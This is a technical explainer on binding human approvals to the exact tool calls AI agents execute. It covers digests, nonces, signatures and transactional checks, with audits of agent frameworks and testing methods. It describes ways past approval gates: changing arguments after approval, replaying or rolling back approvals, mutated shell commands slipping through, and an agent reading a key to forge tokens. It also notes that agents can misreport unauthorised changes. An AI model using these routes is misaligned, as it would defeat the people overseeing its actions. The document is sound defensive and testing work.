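Kodathala and colleagues compared ordinary one-time codes with approvals linked to a specific call in simulated attacks on agents. With the ordinary codes, an attacker who changed a call's arguments after approval succeeded in every trial, because the code would unlock any call. The same attack failed against every design that linked the approval to the call.

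Google's AP2 protocol follows the payment rule closely. It stores the amount as a whole number in a single field and matches allowed payees by the merchant's identifier, not the displayed name. In the researchers' tests, it rejected every attack on this link.

An amount and a payee almost completely specify a payment. Other tool calls may depend on details such as an attachment, a folder or a second recipient, so their approvals have to cover every field.

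### From a tool call to a digest

Tying an approval to what runs starts with the single resolving function from the wholesaler example, which parses the call, fills in defaults and looks up names before the gate decides. Agent Step-Up (ASU), the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, resolves several kinds of argument in this way. It makes file paths absolute, converts email addresses to lower case and represents shell commands as argument arrays. It rejects unknown arguments and allows at most one amount and one currency per call. It can resolve symbolic links only if the executor runs on the same machine as the gateway, since another machine may have different links.

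The resolved call can still take many forms as text, because JSON permits extra spaces and any order of fields. The gate needs a canonical form, in which equal calls have equal bytes. RFC 8785, a published specification for JSON, defines one. It removes unnecessary spaces, sorts the field names, and writes each number and string in one fixed way. Under its rules, the first two lines below both become the third:

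```text
{ "order": "A17", "amount": 100.0, "currency": "EUR" }
{"currency":"EUR", "amount":100, "order":"A17"}

{"amount":100,"currency":"EUR","order":"A17"}
```

RFC 8785 standardises only how JSON is written, so it doesn't add missing fields, change "eur" to "EUR" or merge the two ways of encoding "é". Long numeric identifiers should be text because the standard follows JavaScript's rules for numbers. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, goes further and aims to give actions with the same meaning the same representation, whichever framework produced them. That requires rules for each tool, because nothing in JSON establishes that 100 euros and 10,000 cents are the same amount.

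The gate then computes a digest of the canonical bytes with a hash function such as SHA-256:

digest = SHA-256(canonical form of the resolved call)

The digest is a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the call produces a completely different digest, and nobody has a practical way to construct two calls with the same digest.

If two programs canonicalise a call differently, the executor may reject a valid approval. Kodathala and colleagues found this risk in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers by Python's rules instead of RFC 8785's. A program that followed RFC 8785 would have produced a different digest for three of five sample decimals. The mismatch blocks the call rather than letting an unapproved one run, and storing money as whole cents avoids it. Conversely, if canonicalisation gave two different actions the same bytes, one approval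 would authorise both.

A digest also protects only the fields that go into it. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, defines an action reference as a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the required scope and the time. The hash omits the arguments, so if an agent requested refunds of 100 and 18,400 with the same timestamp, both could have the same reference. The draft uses the reference to match records from different systems, which requires less precision than approval does.

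### A digest taken too early

Even a digest of every field fails if the gate computes it before the call is complete. Suppose the shop's refund tool once had a different default, refunding a flat 100 euros when the amount was missing. The agent requests a refund on order A17, a bulk order worth 18,400 euros, and leaves out the amount. The gate computes a digest of the arguments as the model wrote them. The screen correctly shows a refund of 100 euros, and a staff member approves it on Monday evening.

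Overnight, the shop changes the tool's default amount to the full price of the order. On Tuesday morning the executor loads the call, finds that its digest matches, and fills in the missing amount.

| | Monday, at approval | Tuesday, at execution | Do the digests match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments the model wrote | `{"order":"A17"}` | `{"order":"A17"}` | Yes |
| Resolved call, with the default filled in | `{"amount":100,"currency":"EUR","order":"A17"}` | `{"amount":18400,"currency":"EUR","order":"A17"}` | No |

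If the gate uses the digest in the first row, the shop pays 18,400 euros on an approval for 100. The stored bytes never changed, so stronger cryptography wouldn't have helped. With the digest in the second row, a gate that resolves the call again on Tuesday finds a mismatch and stops. Storing the resolved call on Monday and running that would be simpler still. The executor would then refund 100 euros whatever the new default is, because the stored call already includes the amount.

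An approval to deploy the "latest" build can also end up authorising a newer build than the one the approver had in mind, because the request's digest doesn't change when a new build comes out. If the request specifies build 218 instead, its digest can authorise only that build.

### Who approved it, until when and how often

An approval record combines the resolved action with the circumstances of the approval. One for the refund might look like this:

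```json
{
  "action": {"tool": "refund", "order": "A17",
             "amount_cents": 10000, "currency": "EUR"},
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "session": "session-88",
  "approver": "staff-12",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-06T08:15:00Z",
  "nonce": "a random value for this approval only"
}
```

Tying the approval to an agent and session stops a different agent from using it. The nonce, a random value that the system accepts only once, stops the same agent from using it twice. Teaching slides on authorisation from UT Austin include a few lines of Python that confirm, before execution, that the approval is less than 15 minutes old, the digest of the current action matches, and the nonce is unused. Fifteen minutes is reasonable if the clock starts when the person approves. If it started when the agent asked, a request made on Friday evening would expire before anyone saw it on Monday.

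If the digest and the call are stored in the same database, someone who can change the call can also replace the digest. The gate therefore has to sign the record with a key that the agent can't read. With a keyed hash such as HMAC, the same secret creates and verifies the signature, so anyone who can check an approval can also forge one. A passkey avoids this because the private key stays on the approver's phone, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft, proposes a signed approval that outsiders can check without relying on the company that runs the agent.

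The encoding of the signed fields also matters. If a program joins an identifier and a nonce without a separator, "12" and "3" produce the same text as "1" and "23". ASU avoids this by signing a canonical JSON object that contains the digest, the approval's identifier, the nonce, and the digest of any standing rule the person created at the same time.

A valid signature doesn't show whether an approval has already been used, so the executor also needs a lasting record of used approvals. It has to check and update that record in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two processes that resume the same run could both find the approval unused and each refund the customer.

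The record also has to survive a rollback, in which a developer restores an earlier copy of a run. In five of the agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues tested, the "used" mark was part of the run's own state, so restoring an earlier copy removed the mark and the call ran a second time.

If the executor marks the approval as used and then crashes before paying, the customer may get no refund. Paying first risks a second refund if the executor crashes before marking the approval, so marking it first is usually safer. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that makes them treat a repeated request as the same payment. The executor can send the nonce as that key and retry safely.

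### Running the stored record

The approval screen should also draw its text from the stored record, since binding the approval to a call is no use if the person saw something else. ASU goes further than comparing digests by giving the agent only an identifier while a call awaits approval. Once the person approves, the agent presents the identifier and the gateway runs its stored copy, so the agent cannot substitute a different call. If the agent also resends the arguments and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway refuses the call.

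These checks belong in code that every route to the tool must pass through. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of the content-management system TYPO3, describes an agent whose digest check was attached to one approval screen. A second screen led to the same execution code but supplied no digest. The function that recorded who had approved a call also ignored its own errors, so a destructive call could run without a record of the approver. OpenAI similarly advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because checks on an agent's overall input and output don't cover every tool call.

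### Checking changeable facts in the same step

A record can preserve the approved action, but the conditions around it can still change before it runs. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a reviewer approves publishing a course quiz when the file has a certain digest, no student has attempted the quiz, and it isn't yet public. The program has to confirm each of these facts again just before publishing. If one has changed, it should stop and prepare a new request instead of relying on the old approval.

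Even a last-moment check leaves a short check-to-use gap. When the approvals and the resource are in one database, a transaction can close it. A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes together or not at all. For the approval to edit version 7 of ticket 42, it could contain these two updates:

```sql
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = 3 AND status = 'approved' AND expires_at > now();

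UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed', version = 8
WHERE id = 42 AND version = 7;
```

The program checks that approval 3 covers this edit, then makes two updates in one transaction. It keeps the changes only if each update affected exactly one row, and otherwise undoes both. If the owner withdraws the approval, the database processes the withdrawal either before the transaction, which then fails, or after the edit is complete. The transaction also ensures that the approval can be used only once.

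A transaction like this can't span two separate services, so Santos-Grueiro's defence, CommitGate, uses a reservation instead. The approval service checks the approval and issues a short-lived permit for one exact change to one version of the resource. The service that makes the change then uses up the permit in the same step as the write.

The drawback is that the reservation stays valid for a short time even if the owner withdraws the approval. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the write happens at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. In the web shop example, the deployment service relied on an approval that the agent had read 26 minutes earlier. With a ten-second reservation, a withdrawal could come too late only in roughly the last ten seconds before the write.

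A short reservation can expire before a worker uses it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, sixteen workers shared one client program, and the median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. When reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, almost no changes completed. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes to separate targets then completed.

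The shop can't use a database transaction for its refunds either, because the payment goes through an outside company. It could mark the approval as used just before sending the request, but withdrawing the approval a moment later would have no effect unless the payment company accepted reservations or could cancel the payment.

### What current frameworks bind

Santos-Grueiro examined how three frameworks connect an approval to a call. LangChain's approval component, in version 1.4.4, matches decisions to pending calls by position. If a reviewer approves a 40-euro refund and rejects a 4,000-euro one, but the application returns her decisions in the wrong order, LangChain runs the 4,000-euro refund. OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 runs every pending action after a single confirmation. OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 looks up each decision by the call's identifier and a digest of its arguments.

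OpenHands, like LangChain, doesn't check whether the approval is still valid when the tool runs. According to its documentation, Claude Code does a narrower recheck by resolving a path again when it opens the file. Codex's documentation doesn't specify what a one-time approval covers.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the same question by trying to change calls after approval. They audited ten agent runtimes and were able to measure eight approval mechanisms in them. They tried changing calls first as a party that could resume the paused run through the documented interface, and then as one that could write to the store where the run was saved. Three mechanisms resisted both kinds of interference, one resisted only the first, and four let the party resuming the run change what executed.

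| Runtime and version | What the approval applies to | Who could change the call afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | One call identifier with one set of arguments | Nobody in the test |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | The exact code shown | Nobody in the test |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Arguments that stay on the server | Nobody in the test |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | A pending call in the session store | Someone who can write to the store |
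| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Whatever arguments the saved thread contains on resumption | Someone who can resume the thread |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Whatever arguments the saved thread contains on resumption | Someone who can resume the thread |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | The arguments in the message history that the caller supplies | The caller |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, hook before each call | The arguments that one hook approved | A later hook |

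LangChain's agents run on the LangGraph library. The researchers rated the CrewAI gap low severity. They reviewed OpenClaw's code without running it, so it isn't among the eight.

Passing the binding test doesn't rule out other failures. In the MCP library, nobody could change the arguments after approval, but the server could still show the person misleading text about them, as with the two payments that produced identical requests. The OpenAI Agents SDK also passed, but it was one of the five runtimes in which restoring an earlier state let an approved call run again.

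A failure also matters less if only the operator's own server can resume a run. The researchers note that a careful team can close several of the gaps by resuming runs only from a trusted service and storing approvals with a nonce. The risk is greatest when a browser or the agent itself can reach the message history or the resume function.

Agno's results also show why it is useful to test again after a release. Kumar had reported this kind of substitution in versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and substitution worked in all three. The newest version did fix a simpler fault, in which sending the same approval twice ran the call twice.

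None of the ten runtimes produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify, according to the researchers' reading of the interfaces. The approvals are ordinary unsigned values in the run's state.

### Four designs that go further

CommitGate, ASU, Microsoft's design and Wang's Approval Token each add some of the missing checks. The evidence for them is preliminary. The three research designs come from 2026 preprints, and their creators did most of the evaluation.

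| Design | What it binds | What has to be trustworthy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitGate | The exact change, one valid approval and the listed facts, at the moment of the write | The services that issue approvals and report facts, the policy, and the service that makes the change | Proofs in Lean; tests with LangChain, OpenHands and other systems |
| ASU | The exact call, its approver and a single use | The gateway, the approver's phone and the approval page | Proofs in Tamarin; 27,108 scripted trials |
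| Microsoft's ADR 0030 | The exact action and a single use | The surrounding application, which supplies the display | Attack tests by Kodathala and colleagues |
| Approval Token | Person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry | Two checking programs and their secret key | 118 replayed runs and six live ones |

#### CommitGate

CommitGate starts from approvals that somebody has already given, and it doesn't display anything or ask a person. It collects signed statements from the services that own the relevant facts and looks for one approval that meets every condition. The service that makes the change, which Santos-Grueiro calls the sink, repeats the check in the same step as the write.

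In one test, five models chose their own tools in LangChain and attempted 131 writes to a ticket service. The protected service applied all 62 writes that had a current approval for the exact change, and refused the other 69. Some refusals were unnecessary because the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read would block a write.

An agent could continue its task after a refusal. In the OpenHands deployment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost permission to publish to production in 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, the model followed its instructions and published to a test environment that had its own approval.

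Santos-Grueiro's proofs cover the main rule, that every recorded change had one complete, valid approval at the moment of the write. They assume that every change goes through the protected service, that the check and the write happen as a single indivisible step, and that the services issue true statements. They don't show that the Python code follows the model, or that the policy lists every fact that matters.

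In an early version of the tests, an approval specified only a counter value, so one change could use the approval meant for another even with all the other checks in place. Putting the whole change into the signed approval took about 30 lines of code and stopped all six such attempts.

CommitGate took less than 1 millisecond longer on average than a program that made the same checks directly, in a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The direct program was equally safe, so developers can write the checks into their own service instead. CommitGate's advantage is that several services can share its selection logic, which also reports when a required statement is missing.

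Tying approvals to a version is a bigger problem when many agents change the same thing. With sixteen workers on one shared target, only one in sixteen attempted changes (6.25%) completed, because the first write created a new version and the other fifteen approvals were for the old one. The direct program had the same result, so the limit comes from tying approvals to a version and not from CommitGate. Each of the fifteen changes would need a new approval. If a person has to give it, strict binding adds to the approval fatigue that the gate is meant to avoid.

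#### Agent Step-Up and Microsoft's design

ASU assumes that an attacker completely controls the agent. Its gateway runs on a separate machine, holds the tools' credentials, and serves the approval page directly to the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues scripted four attacks that occur after approval: changing the arguments, reusing an approval, extending a standing rule to a new recipient, and swapping a symbolic link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session, but none succeeded against ASU.

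The researchers also modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. All 53 statements they checked about ASU and several weaker designs came out as expected. The guarantee that a person approved the action that runs depends on three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted part of the screen, only the phone's owner can register its first passkey, and the approval page is honest. When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack. For example, a dishonest page can show one action and have the phone sign another, because the phone doesn't display what it is signing.

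ASU's gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey, excluding network time and the time the person took to decide.

As in the display experiments, the phone itself added nothing measurable. A trusted screen on the agent's own machine gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed only because the phone version let the approver create a standing rule. That rule reduced the success of one attack from 20% to 0% with a fairly attentive simulated approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one, who also approved every later use of the rule. The phone also protects against a compromised screen, which the tests didn't cover, and provides a signature that an outsider can verify in a dispute, though the signature doesn't stop an attack.

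Microsoft's design belongs to its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. ADR stands for "architecture decision record", a short document that explains a design choice, and number 30 sets out an approval that covers one action and works once. It refuses the action if any check fails, and it doesn't accept a language model's answer where the policy requires a person. (Kodathala and colleagues date its acceptance to June 2026, Santos-Grueiro to September.)

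The toolkit was the strongest outside design that Kodathala and colleagues tested. Its digest covers the whole action, so the toolkit returned an error when the researchers changed the arguments after approval or added a hidden recipient. The toolkit leaves the approval screen and limits on repeated requests to the surrounding application, and the researchers could open 50 pending requests without hitting a limit.

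#### Approval Token

Wang designed Approval Token for coding agents and tested it on Claude Code. When a person grants permission, a separate program creates a keyed hash of the seven fields in the table and stores it as a token outside the conversation. Before each call, a second program recomputes the hash from the call it observes and refuses the call if no valid token matches. A token can cover repeated calls until it expires, because none of the seven fields is a nonce.

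Wang replayed 118 earlier runs through the new check. It blocked every run in which a subagent had used the main agent's permission and every run in which a rule took effect in a later session. The later-session runs again involved no real earlier session. Six live runs were consistent with these results.

The token was much less effective against approved commands with extra effects. It stopped none of the test commands that read a file outside the approval. For the approved commit that included an extra file, it changed the outcome of only one run in 20, which isn't statistically significant. The extra effects in these cases came from project scripts, which none of the seven fields covers.

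A standing rule exists before any particular command, so the token's "arguments" field contains a hash of the rule's text, not of the command that later runs. In effect, the token adds identity and time checks to a pattern match that Claude Code already performs.

The prototype also had practical gaps. Its secret key was in an ordinary file, so the agent could read the key with its file-reading tool and use it to create its own tokens. The code for handling live approvals was unfinished and would create a token without confirming that a person had approved the call.

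The same limit would apply to the other designs. ASU would bind the commit command and its arguments, but not the project's script. CommitGate could make the script's contents a condition of the approval, but only if someone had already listed the script in the policy.

#### How far outsiders have checked these results

Kodathala and colleagues' attacks on Microsoft's toolkit are the clearest outside test of any of the four, while CommitGate's outside test is more ambiguous. Santos-Grueiro reports that a later preprint tested its own reconstruction of CommitGate and found that 44.5% of the changes the reconstruction let through were invalid, but responds that it used a different policy and protected service, and that the test included requirements CommitGate doesn't claim to meet. Without a test of the original code under an agreed policy, the figure is weak evidence about CommitGate itself,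 though it suggests that the method is easy to rebuild incorrectly.

### How much of this a small system needs

If the wholesaler keeps its approvals and orders in one database, it can prevent the changes in the refund example without any of the four products. It can resolve each refund once, store the result, show that result to the reviewer, and mark the approval as used just before sending the stored amount to the payment company. Reservations are useful when one service grants approval and another makes the change. Passkey signatures are worth adding if an auditor or customer may later dispute who approved a payment, or if an attacker might take over the machine that shows the approval screen.

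For a coding agent, a digest of the command text is easy to add and stops simple substitution of one command for another. The developer still has to decide which of the files the command uses should be covered by each approval.

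## How can you test that the gate and the executor agree?

Developers usually test agent software one part at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing each tool in isolation. Its sample test calls a search tool with the words "test query" and replaces the search service with a mock, which records the requests it receives. The test then confirms that the tool requested five results for "test query". Five is the tool's default, and a gate can miss default values. But the test doesn't include a gate, so it can't show whether the gate's predicate would have read five, zero or nothing.

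*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) lists sample tests for each component of an agent, such as whether a weather tool returns plausible values for Munich. Tests like these find faults inside a component, but the gate and the executor can disagree even when each works as documented.

In the wholesaler's order B1, the predicate treated a missing amount as 0, while the `refund` function treated it as the whole order. A unit test of the predicate gives it an amount of 18,400 and confirms that it requires human approval. A unit test of `refund` leaves out the amount and confirms that it refunds the whole order. Both tests pass because the fault appears only when the same call goes through both functions. The developer also wrote the test inputs directly as Python objects, so the tests skipped the parser, the schema and the stored copy.

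### One test through the whole pipeline

An end-to-end agreement test starts from the raw text a model might produce, sends it through the real pipeline, and records the request that would have moved the money:

```python
def check_agreement(raw_text):
    ledger = Recorder()                    # replaces the payment service
    run = start(StubModel(raw_text), payments=ledger)

    if run.rejected_input:
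        assert ledger.requests == []
        return

    seen, held = run.predicate_input, run.is_waiting
    if held:
        assert ledger.requests == []       # no payment before approval
        shown = read_card(run.screen_text)
        load(run.save()).approve()         # store, reload, then approve

    [request] = ledger.requests            # exactly one payment
    paid = to_refund(request)              # 950000 pence -> 9,500 GBP
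    assert seen == paid
    if held:
        assert shown == paid
    assert needs_approval(paid) == held    # same decision on the real call
```

The comparisons use the canonical form, so 40 and 40.0 count as equal. The recorder sits at the last point the company controls, where `refund` contacts the payment service. If the recorder replaced `refund` itself, the test would miss the defaults `refund` adds.

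With the wholesaler's original code, orders B1 and B2 fail both the comparison of calls and the comparison of decisions. Order B3 fails only the comparison of calls, because its predicate ignores the currency and gives the same answer for 9,500 pounds as for 9,500 with no currency. The comparison of decisions is still useful because it works on products that don't expose what their predicate read.

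A gate and an executor can also agree on a call and still apply the wrong rule to it. If someone mistyped the $10,000 limit as $100,000, every assertion above would pass. The tests need a separate check that every payment in the ledger over $10,000 has an approval.

The helper functions `read_card` and `to_refund` shouldn't reuse the pipeline's conversion code, because a mistake in shared code could affect both sides of the comparison in the same way and the test would miss it. Santos-Grueiro gives the same warning about the CommitGate experiments, where the protected service and the program that checked it could share errors in policy or in how they wrote out data.

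The stub model returns fixed text, so a model's caution can't affect the result. In nine of Li's 46 live trials with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model never issued a command, so the gate had nothing to check. Li also ran four of the products on scripted model output, and Kodathala and colleagues used stub models throughout their audit of agent runtimes.

Tests of a gate also need controls. Li ran 56 control trials, 20 with harmless commands that should run and 36 with commands the gate or sandbox should stop, and all 56 came out as expected. Without controls, a gate that somebody forgot to switch on would look like one with many flaws. For the wholesaler, a 40-dollar refund has to go through and a fully specified refund of 18,400 dollars has to stop. Briefly restoring an old bug is also useful, to confirm that the test fails.

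### Which inputs to send

The refund call has three fields, and each can arrive in at least seven forms:

| Form | `order` | `amount` | `currency` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | `"B3"` | `9500` | `"GBP"` |
| Missing | left out | left out | left out |
| Null | `null` | `null` | `null` |
| Empty | `""` | `""` | `""` |
| Numeric text | `"3"` | `"9500"` | `"826"` |
| Text with separators | `"B-3"` | `"9,500"` | `"G.B.P."` |
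| Wrong type | `3` | `true` | `["GBP"]` |

That makes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. If `null` means "missing", as in OpenAI's strict mode, the wholesaler's resolving function should accept the nine in which the order is valid and the amount and currency are each valid, missing or null. The ledger has to stay empty for the other 334.

It also matters that the customer on order B3 paid in pounds. If the customer had paid in dollars, the gate and the executor would both treat a missing currency as dollars, and the test would pass despite the fault.

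Testers often cut such a list down by covering every pair of forms instead of every combination, since many faults need only two fields to interact. Number the forms from 0 to 6. For each of the 49 combinations of order and amount, give the currency the form

currency = (order + amount) mod 7

Every pair of forms in any two fields then appears in exactly one test. This takes at least 49 tests, because the order and the amount alone have 49 pairs of forms. The reduction in tests grows quickly with more fields. Eight fields with seven forms each have 5,764,801 combinations, but 49 tests can still cover every pair.

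For the refund tool, though, the 49 tests miss the fault in order B3, which appears only when a call has a valid order, a valid amount and no currency. Only one test pairs a valid amount with a missing currency, and it also lacks the order, so the pipeline rejects it before the currency matters. Any set of 49 tests that covers all the pairs has only seven with a valid order, and those include at most three of the nine acceptable calls.

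With a stub model, the 343 tests should run quickly enough to keep them all. For a tool with many fields, it is better to cover the pairs of acceptable forms first, then add calls with one bad field each.

### Generated inputs

A table of forms tests one value for each form, and somebody has to think of the forms. In property-based testing, the developer instead states a property that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs and tries to break it. Hypothesis is the usual library for Python:

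```python
@given(raw_refund_texts())
def test_gate_and_executor_agree(raw_text):
    check_agreement(raw_text)
```

The developer writes the generator `raw_refund_texts`. It should produce text rather than parsed objects, because JSON text can contain the same field twice, which a Python object can't. It should also often produce awkward values, such as amounts just above and below 10,000 dollars in each currency, or identifiers above 2⁵³.

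When a test fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that still fails. It might reduce a long call with odd spacing and an amount of 48,213.07 to one with order B3, an amount of 1 and no currency, which makes the cause almost obvious. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) prompts a coding agent to write tests of this kind, raise the number of generated examples to 1,000, and report the minimal failing input with a short script that reproduces the bug.

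Other properties cover single parts of the pipeline:

- Idempotence: normalising a call twice gives the same result as normalising it once. Converting dollars to cents fails this test, as does removing a single trailing space from text that ends in two.
- Round trip: a call that the program stores and loads again is equal to the original.
- Distinct cards: two calls with different digests never produce the same approval card. Kodathala and colleagues test this for their gateway. The two MCP payments of 10 and 10,000 that produced identical requests would have failed it.

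Idempotence doesn't establish agreement. Trimming spaces is idempotent, and OpenClaw still ran the wrong program because only its gate trimmed them.

Generated tests also produce false alarms. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) introduced an agent that writes and runs property tests for Python packages. The agent reported 984 failures as likely bugs, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026). Before reporting a failure, it checks that the failure is repeatable, that some caller could supply the input, and that the code was meant to have the property. For an approval gate, some caller can nearly always supply the input, so "nobody would send that" is a poor reason to close a report. The caller is a model that can emit any text, and an attacker may be steering it.

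### Two parsers, one input

Differential fuzzing gives the same generated input to two programs that should agree and reports any difference in their outputs. It suits parsers because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input. If the wholesaler's gate uses JavaScript's JSON parser and the executor uses Python's, the test gives both parsers the same text and compares the canonical results.

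Changing a valid call produces better test inputs than generating completely random text, because both parsers would reject nearly all random text. The change could be repeating a field, altering the case of its name or lengthening a number. The worst outcome is that both parsers accept the text and return different values. A text that only one parser accepts also needs attention, because the gate may fail open on an error that does not occur in the executor.

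The method has long been used outside AI. In the 2014 Frankencerts study, Brubaker and colleagues recombined parts of real website certificates into more than eight million new ones and gave them to the main libraries that check certificates. They found 208 discrepancies, including serious security flaws.

Shell commands are harder to compare because Bash doesn't expose its parse of a command, so Li compared each gate's decision with what Bash did. Li gave each command to the product's unmodified checker and separately ran it in Bash, inside a container with no network and a freshly reset project folder. Three monitors recorded the programs that started, changes to chosen files outside the project, and changes to files inside it. A gate failed if it allowed a command that had a forbidden effect.

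Li counted a command only if it had a forbidden effect when Bash ran it. Of 3,000 mutated commands, 315 had none, and a gate that lets such a command through has done no harm. Li also replayed 34 demonstrations from past security advisories, 33 of which still had a forbidden effect. The table shows the results under a read-only policy:

| Product | Cases from past advisories allowed, of 33 | Mutated commands allowed, of 2,685 |
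|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 3.9% |
| Mistral Vibe | 4 | 3.9% |
| Codex | 7 | 3.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 6.9% |
| OpenCode | 10 | 10.3% |
| Roo Code | 17 | 28.0% |
| Qwen Code | 21 | 30.4% |
| Cline | 21 | 48.7% |

Two products still allowed 21 of the advisory cases, even though the cases were public and ready to use as tests. Every past flaw should become a regression test, including flaws in other companies' products, because many gates check commands for the same shell.

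The percentages for mutated commands depend heavily on which mutations Li chose. A single fault can make hundreds of inputs fail, and Li traced the failures across all the tests to 17 separate causes. A team that fuzzes its own gate should count causes as well as failing inputs, or a bug that triggers many failures will hide the others.

### Changes between approval and execution

The same end-to-end test can cover the check-to-use gap. The refund is already waiting in storage at one point in the test, so the test can change something before it continues:

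| Change while the refund waits | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits the stored amount | No payment |
| The approver withdraws the approval | No payment |
| A new release changes the tool's default amount | The approved amount, or a new request for approval |
| Two processes resume the same run | One payment |
| A developer restores an earlier copy of a finished run and resumes it | No second payment |
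| A colleague edits an unrelated order | Payment as approved |

The last row is there because a gate that refuses everything would pass the others. Santos-Grueiro likewise tested each of three small services on four cases it should accept and four it should refuse, with the expected results fixed in advance.

With no protection, the services applied all 12 unauthorised changes. When they rechecked the resource just before the write, they still applied nine. When they checked the full approval in the same step as the write, with or without CommitGate in front, they applied none of the unauthorised changes and accepted all 12 authorised ones.

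That result depended partly on when each change became invalid. The recheck stopped two of the three changes that were already invalid when it ran, but none of the three that became invalid afterwards. A test that makes its change only before the recheck would miss those later failures. Random delays rarely place a change in the few milliseconds between the recheck and execution, so the test should pause the program at a chosen line, make the change and let the program continue.

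### What counts as a failure

An oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the result was right. The agent's own account is a bad oracle for approvals, since an agent can report success on a change it had no permission to make. Kodathala and colleagues judged success by a mock ledger, never by what the agent reported. In Santos-Grueiro's study of service agents, the oracle reads only the logs of the services that own the approvals and the data. For the LangChain tests, Santos-Grueiro wrote the oracle without using CommitGate's code.

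The program that scores a test can also have bugs. Wang planted a marker in a file that the approval didn't cover and counted a failure if the marker appeared in a tool's output. The first version of the scoring program also required that the product had denied no calls during the run. In four runs, the agent read the file but Claude Code denied another call, so the program scored those runs as safe. Wang noticed this while reviewing a sample by hand. Matching each denial to its own call raised the number of failures from 16 of 20 runs to all 20.

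A marker also detects only the failure it was planted for. In Wang's test of the approved commit, 19 of the 20 runs included at least one other call that ran even though the study's policy didn't allow it. The reported rate of 9 in 20 doesn't include those calls.

Logs can't settle some questions. Lilienthal and Hong labelled agents' plans by hand because tool descriptions don't show whether a later call relies on an earlier read, which depends on the task. *AgenTest* (2026), a method for testing agents against business rules, uses code to check arguments, states and the order of events, and uses a language model only for rules on conversation. The model must quote the record to support its judgement, and if the quotations can't be verified, the result stays undecided. An undecided result is more useful than a guess, as long as nobody counts it as a pass.

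### What zero failures can tell you

Suppose the wholesaler runs 3,000 independent random trials and finds no mismatch. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the generator always includes a currency, the test will find no failures even if every call without a currency fails. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works. Even for ordinary traffic, a 0.1% mismatch rate would mean 50 mismatches a year in 50,000 refunds.

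The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 examples from Hypothesis are not, because the library avoids repeats and deliberately tries unusual values. This helps it find faults but makes it less suitable for estimating how common they are. To estimate the rate for real traffic, the wholesaler could replay a random sample of calls from its logs.

Small samples support much weaker claims. Claude Code blocked all 19 of Wang's attempts to reach the network through the shell, but the 95% confidence interval still includes failure rates up to 16.8%.

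The formula doesn't apply to Li's result for ShellPlan, no failures in 4,174 attack cases, because Li chose the cases deliberately and the same command can appear in more than one set. If it did apply, the bound would be 0.07%. Li also tested ShellPlan on commands from 60 recorded agent sessions and a public collection of shell commands. Apart from exceptions the design already allows for, ShellPlan wrongly allowed none of 348. That gives a bound of about 0.9%, but only if commands from the same session are independent, which is doubtful.

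### What a proof adds

A proof covers every input to a model of the system, including inputs that nobody would generate. It says nothing about anything the model leaves out, so its assumptions make a good list of things to test:

| Design | What the proof establishes | An assumption to test |
|---|---|---|
| CommitGate | Every recorded change had one complete, valid approval at the moment of the write | The Python services behave like the model |
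| ASU | A person approved the action that runs | Different calls always produce different cards |
| ShellPlan | No part of the command text reaches a shell, and only listed programs run | Each listed program reads its options as its entry describes |

This is why Kodathala and colleagues test for distinct cards. They assume in their model that different calls look different, and the property test provides evidence that this is true of the code. Li's audits did the same for ShellPlan's entries, and the first audit found nine wrong entries for which the assumption was false. The proof was still valid, but it didn't apply to those commands.

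In Santos-Grueiro's model, a signature is a yes-or-no flag and the record of used approvals only grows. A real service deletes old records and sometimes crashes, so its tests should delete an old entry and replay its approval, and also stop the service halfway through a write. Kodathala and colleagues' model leaves out expiry times and any free text that a standing rule allows to vary, so only tests can cover those.

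Proofs need controls too, because a model in which nothing ever runs would satisfy every safety statement. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also showed that approved actions can run in their model. When they removed the step that uses up an approval, only the statement about single use failed. Of the 139 theorems in Santos-Grueiro's Lean files, 20 are counterexamples that show where a guarantee stops holding. One shows that a service can apply an unauthorised change if it relies on a check made before authorisation was withdrawn.

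### Checks in production

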